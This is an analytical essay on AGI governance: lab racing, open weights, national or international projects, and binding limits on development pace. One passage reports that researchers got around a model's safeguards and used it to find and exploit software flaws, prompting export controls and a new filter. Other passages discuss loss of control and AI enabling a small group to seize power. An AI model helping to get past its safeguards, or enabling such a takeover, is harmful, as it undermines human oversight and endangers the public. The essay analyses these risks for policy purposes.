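Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading lab can do more to influence the others to improve, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works for a lab that is behind, though less powerfully.

Critics think the acceleration matters more. When careful people start a lab because they distrust the existing ones, those labs have one more competitor to worry about. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs race out of fear of one another, with each chief executive convinced that he is "the safe pair of hands". If Herbst is right, the premise that others will build AGI anyway is partly self-fulfilling.

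Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames the split between them for a race-like dynamic. These are journalists' judgements, and nobody can test what would have happened without Anthropic, though Google and Meta would have been competing in any case.

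Some of the criticism comes from Anthropic's own researchers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei says this motive is not what the "race to the top" means.

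Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the same reply, which Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger said that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger's admission weakens the case for racing to be first. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, a careful lab isn't much safer than a careless one, and the time lost to racing matters more. Suppose the careful lab in the earlier example would run an 18% risk instead of 10%. Its entry would then lower the average risk by only two points, so entering would help only if the time lost to racing raised the risk by less than that.

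Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that the labs are forced to race. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run unsupervised for long periods. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop working on these with almost no effect on their projected revenue. That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's business plan as centred on AI that improves AI.

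Defenders of mission-bound companies answer that critics are making the wrong comparison. In Amodei's view, the alternative to Anthropic is other companies building AGI without its influence, which he believes would be more dangerous. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

Karnofsky denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off slowing down together but each gains by defecting. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If so, a careful lab that stopped would mostly give up its place to a less careful one.

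This is a better reason for Anthropic to stay in the race now than it was to join. The field was smaller when Anthropic started in 2021, so one more well-funded lab could change the pace more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion alleges that Amodei told early investors the company wouldn't advance the frontier. Anthropic's models are now among the strongest anyone can buy. A lab that kept such a promise would have added much less to the race, though by Amodei's account it would also have had less influence on its rivals.

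Neither man thinks careful companies are enough by themselves. Karnofsky writes, "We can't leave this up to the companies", and Amodei now wants legislation to limit the pace of all frontier labs, including his own.

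## The case for open and competitive development

Supporters of open and competitive development want to put AGI in so many hands that no single developer's character matters much, instead of relying on a few careful people. Most of them think labs should publish weights and research so that a few firms can't keep AGI to themselves. They also think competition should set the pace of development, rather than regulators or an agreement among the leading labs.

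One can support competition without supporting openness, and vice versa. OpenAI defends competition but keeps its best models on its own servers, while a government project with no competitors could publish everything it made.

### Power in many hands

Mark Zuckerberg defends both views in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that a single benevolent superintelligence is impossible because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others, so safety has to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He also argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their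 own systems.

Zuckerberg concludes that the most dangerous thing leading labs could do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if their reasons sound responsible. A lab bound by a mission might consider it a duty to keep such models to itself.

In July 2026 more than 150 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that customers who run a model themselves can't get locked into one supplier. It also argues that openness helps safety, because outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that only its maker can detect.

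How much outsiders can find out about a model depends on what the lab publishes besides the weights. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in a survey of the debate that weights without the training data may not be enough to assess a model. Many would-be testers also lack the computing power to assess one thoroughly.

The argument about power is most concrete for people living under repressive governments. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, a company holds her questions and a government can demand them, but if she runs a model on her own laptop, they stay private. Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone are still too weak to run the agents activists need.

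His example shows a gap in Zuckerberg's plan, which relies mostly on free services that Meta runs, with only "some" open models. Meta promises a mode so private that even Meta can't see what a user does. But Meta could still change or withdraw the service, so wide access to a company's AI doesn't give people the control that a downloaded copy does.

### Letting competition set the pace

Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. Rivals copy an innovation within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. He fears that a rule delaying American releases by one month could let foreign labs get ahead. He wants labs to share checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) with the government instead of having a fixed review period. Officials and the labs' engineers could use the checkpoints to fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public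 gets the finished model.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom CSET quotes, warned that requiring licences for large models would "dramatically slow down innovation", and accused some big companies of lobbying for licences to avoid competing with open source. According to the open letter, competition also lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI, and premature restrictions would drive developers abroad.

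Advocates of open and competitive development still see a role for government. The signatories want it to expand access to computing power and pay for shared datasets. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs. He also concedes that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking extra time over new risks may be safer. So the right pace depends on the size of the lead, which somebody has to judge.

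Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for this view, as Zuckerberg recognises. He expects labs to fall behind if they don't devote substantial computing power to it. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else's AI combined. His solution is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive while using most of it for people's own goals.

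But competition gives each lab a reason to keep its chips for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Zuckerberg says the labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour. He therefore relies on competitors to cooperate when they would have the most to gain from not doing so.

### From OpenAI's promise to Kimi K3

OpenAI initially favoured openness. Its founding announcement, quoted in Fortune (2015), said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that the organisation would share any patents with the world. Another early OpenAI statement said that it wouldn't keep information private for private benefit, but expected to need formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds.

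OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would release only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious uses. The company then released larger versions in stages, and in November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights).

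By then OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review, and some researchers thought withholding the model had been pointless because others had already reproduced it. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had released larger models, but it finished the staged release anyway, as a test case for more powerful models.

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but not the model's weights, and it disclosed even less about GPT-4. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. OpenAI's early exception to openness had covered safety, but keeping secrets from competitors looks a lot like private benefit.

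Meta became the best-known American advocate of open models, beginning with Llama in 2023. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from concentrating power, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later he said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In April 2026 Meta launched a proprietary model, Muse Spark, the first from its new superintelligence lab, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

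Meta changed course again in August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power was much the same in 2024 and 2026, so it can't explain why Meta closed its main model in between.

By that time Chinese labs were ahead in open weights, and the Atlantic Council reports that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have consistently come from them. According to a Stanford HAI brief, DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, a strong open-weight model, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, started to publish weights too. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight models in almost six years, which researchers cited by The Decoder saw as a direct response to Chinese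 competition.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. According to the Atlantic Council, it ranked fourth among all models on one widely used index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and the industry responded with the open letter. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

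### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Labs compete for researchers, who like to publish. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, observed that researchers have strong incentives to share code, because sharing brings them recognition and lets others replicate their results. A lab that publishes nothing is therefore a less attractive employer.

Publishing weights can also let a model reach more users than its maker could serve. Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that once the weights are out, other companies can run the model in their own data centres. Moonshot can still sell access to its own version. American limits on chip exports make this strategy more attractive to Chinese labs, though Chan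 doesn't think they fully explain it.

A free model also limits what rivals can charge. That suits companies that profit from something else, such as Meta, which sells advertising, or Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for about $12.9 billion, and promised that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. Many of the companies that signed the open letter gain from cheap models, so its long list of signatories is weak evidence that open weights are safe. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest.

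Governments have their own reasons to encourage publication. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a way to make up for its shortage of computing power and to give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their chips for. Lawfare compares free models to the subsidised equipment that China once used to enter foreign telecoms markets. The model costs a country almost nothing, but the chips and other technology needed to use it are expensive.

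Training costs, however, give companies a reason to keep their models closed. CSET points out that customers who can use an open model may stop paying for a closed one, which leaves its developer less money to invest in research. Publishing its best model also makes it easier for competitors to imitate a company's work, and if a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg thinks, that is a large loss. OpenAI and Google deal with this by offering separate families of open models while keeping their most capable systems closed.

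The Chinese government could also order an end to openness. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech in July 2026, but he went on to call for security and control (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai earlier that month to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, possibly even by barring public release.

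In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft left out technology that was already public and offered simpler licensing for open-source exports. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which China releases basic models freely, reviews frontier ones and keeps the most sensitive at home. If they are right, the world can't count on Chinese labs to publish a model as strong as AGI.

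### Objections and replies

The open letter concedes that nobody can recall published weights, but argues that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since attackers can breach them. That is true, though a theft doesn't give the weights to everyone, as publication does. Krakovna thought it would be "extremely unsafe" to publish all the code needed to run an AGI. She preferred to judge each kind of information separately, drawing on an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For instance, a lab could publish the part of the code that defines the system's goals, so that the public could check them without being able to run the system.

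Dario Amodei says in Anthropic's response to the letter that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Another objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't see how they use it. Defenders of openness reply that the people protecting computer systems need models as good as the attackers'. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face, which he says used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Amodei doubts that wide access always favours the defence. He worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

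Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would focus on controlling the physical materials and developing cures faster. If harmful cases emerge, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy". But once Meta had published a model's weights, it could change only its later releases, so waiting for the first case is a poor plan for a danger as serious as a pandemic.

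Openness also helps rivals. CSET warns that a country short of chips can skip the most expensive part of the work by adapting a model someone else has trained. Just Security counters that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China down, and would send users around the world to Chinese models. This argument has become stronger as Chinese labs have taken the lead in open weights.

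Closed labs still lose some of their advantage through distillation, in which rivals train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without needing its weights. Amodei thinks this can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier. He worries most about an authoritarian government secretly training a powerful model for its army and police, and a ban on open weights wouldn't prevent that.

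### What a release adds

Defenders of open weights have a more general reply to worries about misuse, the argument from marginal risk. On this argument, what counts against a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

In an invented example, criminals using existing tools would carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and a newly published model would raise this to 104. They might use the new model in 60 of those attacks, but 56 of the 60 would have happened anyway. The marginal risk is the four additional attacks, and the release is justified if its benefits outweigh them. This reasoning fits the later stages of GPT-2's release, when other people had already reproduced the model.

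Anthropic has used a similar argument for its own closed models. When a US export-control order led it to switch off two models worldwide in June 2026, the company objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web considers this the same argument that the open letter made a month later, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules.

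GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can filter requests and ban users. But if a lab published the weights of an equally capable model, criminals could run it without filters or monitoring. The right comparison for an open model is therefore with other open models, or with closed ones whose safeguards don't work.

Small marginal risks can also add up. If ten labs in turn publish slightly better models, and each model adds four attacks a year, the total rises from 100 to 140, although every lab can truthfully say that it added only four. The marginal benefit of a new model also shrinks if people can already download one as good. The new model then matters mostly for price competition and for which country supplies it, both of which American supporters of open weights emphasise.

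The argument is more convincing for a laptop-sized model like Muse Glimmer than for the first open model that can do something seriously dangerous, because that first model has no open equivalent to compare it with. To find out whether a new model is the first of this kind, a lab has to test what people can do with it that they couldn't do before, and do so before publishing the weights.

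## The case for a public or international project

A lab decides whether to publish its model's weights, and that decision affects everyone else. Supporters of a public project think a company shouldn't make a decision this important. They want a government, or several governments together, to build AGI or at least to direct the companies that do.

### Why take AGI away from companies

AGI could cost people their jobs, upset the military balance between countries or, if its builders lost control of it, kill everyone. But very few people have a say in how the labs build it, because founders hold so many of the votes at SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic. A mission-bound board may make good decisions, but the public can't remove it if it doesn't. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and legislators can cut off its money.

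A single national project would also end the race between domestic labs. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of the next American lab and eight months ahead of the best foreign one. It can spend only one month on extra safety work before a competitor catches up. If the American labs merged, the combined project could spend up to eight months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opposes nationalisation but takes this argument seriously. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he writes that a leading developer might need to pause at some critical level of capability to test more safeguards. Pausing is harder if less cautious rivals are close behind.

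The lead is useful only if nobody steals the model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. He wrote that no company had yet reached level three, at which a lab can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a hostile state would require level four or five, and probably the help of intelligence agencies, which could guard one project more easily than several companies.

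Belfield also expected training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. This expense is a weaker reason for a public project now, because the companies have found investors. Anthropic alone has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power.

### Four public designs

The national design takes its name from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. The US government would fund and run the work and keep the results secret, mainly to stay ahead of China. Bostrom names Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, as an advocate.

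In the CERN design, several countries would fund and run a shared laboratory, as they do at the European physics centre that operates the Large Hadron Collider. Membership could be limited to Western allies or open to the whole world. Bostrom thinks other powers would find this fairer than an American project, but he doubts that a laboratory could keep spies out if its staff came from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. CERN doesn't have this problem because its physicists have little reason to hide their results.

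Intelsat was a treaty organisation, based in Washington, that built a global satellite network. Member countries owned shares and received a financial return, and their votes depended on how much they had invested and how much they used the system. To protect smaller members, one of its two governing bodies gave each country a single vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The US dominated at first, but other countries gradually gained power. An AGI project on this model could therefore start under American leadership without a commitment to keep it.

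Belfield himself proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and AI companies to carry out the largest training runs at highly secure shared sites. The members would start with a pilot project and increase their investment if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the partnership would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country.

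His plan relies on countries' need for advanced chips to get them to cooperate. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and countries that failed the check couldn't import the chips. This is easier to enforce than nuclear export controls. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. But the plan gives little leverage over a country that can make good enough chips itself. It also assumes that computing power will remain the main driver of progress.

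Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. That is too slow if *AI 2027* is roughly right about when AI will automate programming.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom wants to leave AGI with one or more companies, but to let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. In his example, an American company called AGI Corp welcomes investment even from America's rivals, perhaps up to 20% for each country. Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy shares that carry extra votes. The company's board would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for oversight.

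The US government could still regulate the company and even stop it from developing more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise believable, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys, and the American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed approvals.

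| Design | Control | Incentives | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | One government | National advantage | Secret, even from most legislators |
| CERN | Member governments jointly | Shared science and benefits | Shared among members, with a high risk of leaks |
| Intelsat | Governments, mostly by size of investment | Influence and a financial return | Members see decisions; weights can stay closed |
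| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Access to chips, shared security | Shared among allies at secure sites |
| Open global investment | Company boards and shareholders, under government rules | Profit for a wide group of investors | Disclosure to investors; weights can stay closed |

Bostrom claims that a company could represent the world better than a democratic government. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in the national project, its global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is lower, at 0.90 to 0.92.

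The comparison is very different within the US. Under the same assumption, Americans would share a national project equally, whereas the richest 1% of them own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares. The calculation also assumes that owning a company means controlling it. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy Anthropic shares, but even Amazon's and Google's large stakes carry no votes. Bostrom says votes should also be widely distributed, but founders have little reason to agree.

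He argues that people protect what they own, so if powerful people in many countries held shares in AGI Corp, they would have a reason to oppose its seizure or sabotage. A foreign government could expect to profit from the company's success instead of only fearing it. He concedes that this is not enough to make rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make those projects less urgent.

Bostrom's best argument is feasibility. Company law and stock exchanges already exist, investors would provide the money, and the labs' present owners would have less reason to resist. He agrees that a United Nations project could be more inclusive, but governments might take many years to set it up, and the countries that would have to pay for it might refuse. His argument has become stronger since he wrote in June 2025, as SpaceX and Anthropic are now both listed on the stock market.

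One objection is that the model enriches people who already own shares. If AGI Corp's value rose twentyfold, a $1,000 investor would gain $19,000 and a $1 billion investor would gain $19 billion, while people with no savings would gain nothing directly. Founders and early investors would do better than later investors, because they bought in before the public could.

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he thinks they would probably have even less under realistic alternatives such as an American national project or a privately held company. Charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits could pay for public services.

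If AGI made its owners extremely rich, voters might want a special tax on the windfall, but the government would have promised investors not to impose one. Ordinary taxes might still raise a great deal, but mostly for the countries where the company and its shareholders pay them. So the objection has force unless the sharing of profits is settled before the investors buy.

### Ending one race and speeding up another

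None of the public designs stops anyone outside the project from competing with it. Intelsat didn't prevent the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a rival satellite system, Intersputnik. For the world to have a single AGI project, every capable country would have to agree separately to give up its own, which Bostrom considers a remote prospect.

A merger of American labs could speed up the international race. China might reasonably see it as preparation for military use and respond by spending more, spying more and merging its own labs. In the earlier example, this might cut the American lead from eight months to four. The merged project would still have more time for safety than the one month its leading lab had before the merger.

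But its leaders might be less willing to use that time, because a government may fear that coming second means military defeat, whereas a company that comes second loses sales. In the eight-week delay example, a merger lowers p, the chance that a rival ships first, but raises L, the loss from coming second. This is part of why Barnett and Scher rate the risks of both war and loss of control as high in their national-project scenario.

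The case for a national project is strongest if the closest competitors are all American and the foreign ones are far behind. Eight months is probably too high an estimate of the American lead, since Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones. With a lead that short, an international agreement would do more for safety than merging the American labs.

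### The risk of a coup

The Manhattan Project is also a warning about secret government work, because voters and legislators can't hold a project to account if they don't know about it. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that they were told very little. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

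A secret national project to build AGI would be more dangerous than the one that built the atomic bomb. People who want to seize power normally need thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them, and any of these can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a few people in charge of the systems might not need anyone else's cooperation. The security that keeps foreign spies out of a national project also keeps out journalists, independent scientists and the political opposition.

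Supporters can fairly reply that a company with AGI could attempt the same thing, and that nobody elected its chief executive. Both cases are dangerous because nobody independent can refuse. Bostrom prefers a company regulated by a government because each could block the other. An allied or international project might offer similar protection if several governments had to approve important decisions, but that would slow it down in an emergency.

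### What the US government already controls

In 2026, the US government showed that it can influence the release of models and their use by its own agencies without owning a frontier lab.

President Trump signed an executive order on testing on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

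*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates significant new institutions and classified tests. The government has since supported outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had released the two models only that week. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

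The government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers had reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards and using the model to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could do the same, including much weaker ones. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

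The government didn't publish its order, its reasons or the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Commerce Department regularly uses private letters under that law to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

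This episode weakens the claim that private firms alone decide what happens to AGI. It also exposes a problem with Bostrom's model, since foreigners could own shares in an American lab and still suddenly lose access to its AI systems.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how Claude could be used, not over its release. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, but its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court's opinion. In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove them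 within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

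Like supporters of a public project, the Pentagon's supporters argue that a company shouldn't overrule an elected government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. But the dispute also supports Bostrom's worry about concentrated power. Anthropic could refuse because it was a separate company and could take the government to court. In a national project, the model's developers would work for the government and might be able to refuse only by resigning.

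On 5 June, while this dispute was still in the courts, Trump signed a memorandum that makes such refusals harder. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or significantly change it without government approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

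The same memorandum criticises earlier administrations for depending on single suppliers and tells agencies to buy the best models from several companies. This is close to the opposite of a Manhattan Project, because private companies continue to compete, pay for the training runs and decide when to start them. The government wants reliable access to their models and some power over their release.

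## The case for binding limits on the pace of development

Supporters of binding limits would leave AGI development to the companies but restrict their freedom to decide when to train the next model. They want pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily halting development.

Supporters of binding limits start from the point that a lab can slow itself down but can't slow its rivals. A common rule, one that binds every competing lab at once, would slow the rivals too. In the eight-week example, the rule reduces p, the chance of being beaten, to zero, so the directors should wait whenever the harm averted exceeds the lost funding. With the earlier figures of $5 billion and $2 billion, they would wait, although a 50% chance of being beaten had led them to allow the release. If the rule misses one capable lab, p stays above zero and some of the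 pressure to release remains.

The leading labs accept this reasoning. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took the same position in September. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki thinks OpenAI will hold back its own models as necessary but needs international coordination to enforce safety commitments on everyone.

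### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within a day or so. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab.

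The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't propose a limit or name anyone to enforce one, so people who disagree about today's pace could all sign it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, as saying that most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. On Ball's reading, the letter is about restraining an acceleration that hasn't fully arrived.

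### Amodei's waiting period and thresholds

Amodei went further in September and proposed a three-step plan. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

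In November he turned the plan into five principles for American legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, these companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model, started using one internally, or released one. The government or licensed testers could block both training and releases. The law would also require embedded evaluators.

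The last two principles would directly limit the pace of development. One would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The other would bar a lab from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

A 90-day waiting period would hardly affect a lab that took a year to build each model, since its researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. But if AI cut the work to one month, the wait would be three times as long as the work. The rule therefore restrains recursive self-improvement much more than ordinary progress.

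Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security but not to make future models more capable. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days he proposed roughly indicates how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone.

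Congress has passed none of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

### OpenAI's successive thresholds

On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

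In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a commentary, the writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". OpenAI had been firmer about enforcement in September, when its global affairs chief asked Congress for mandatory national requirements and governments for shared rules on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

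OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model that has not yet had its later training predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of two means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

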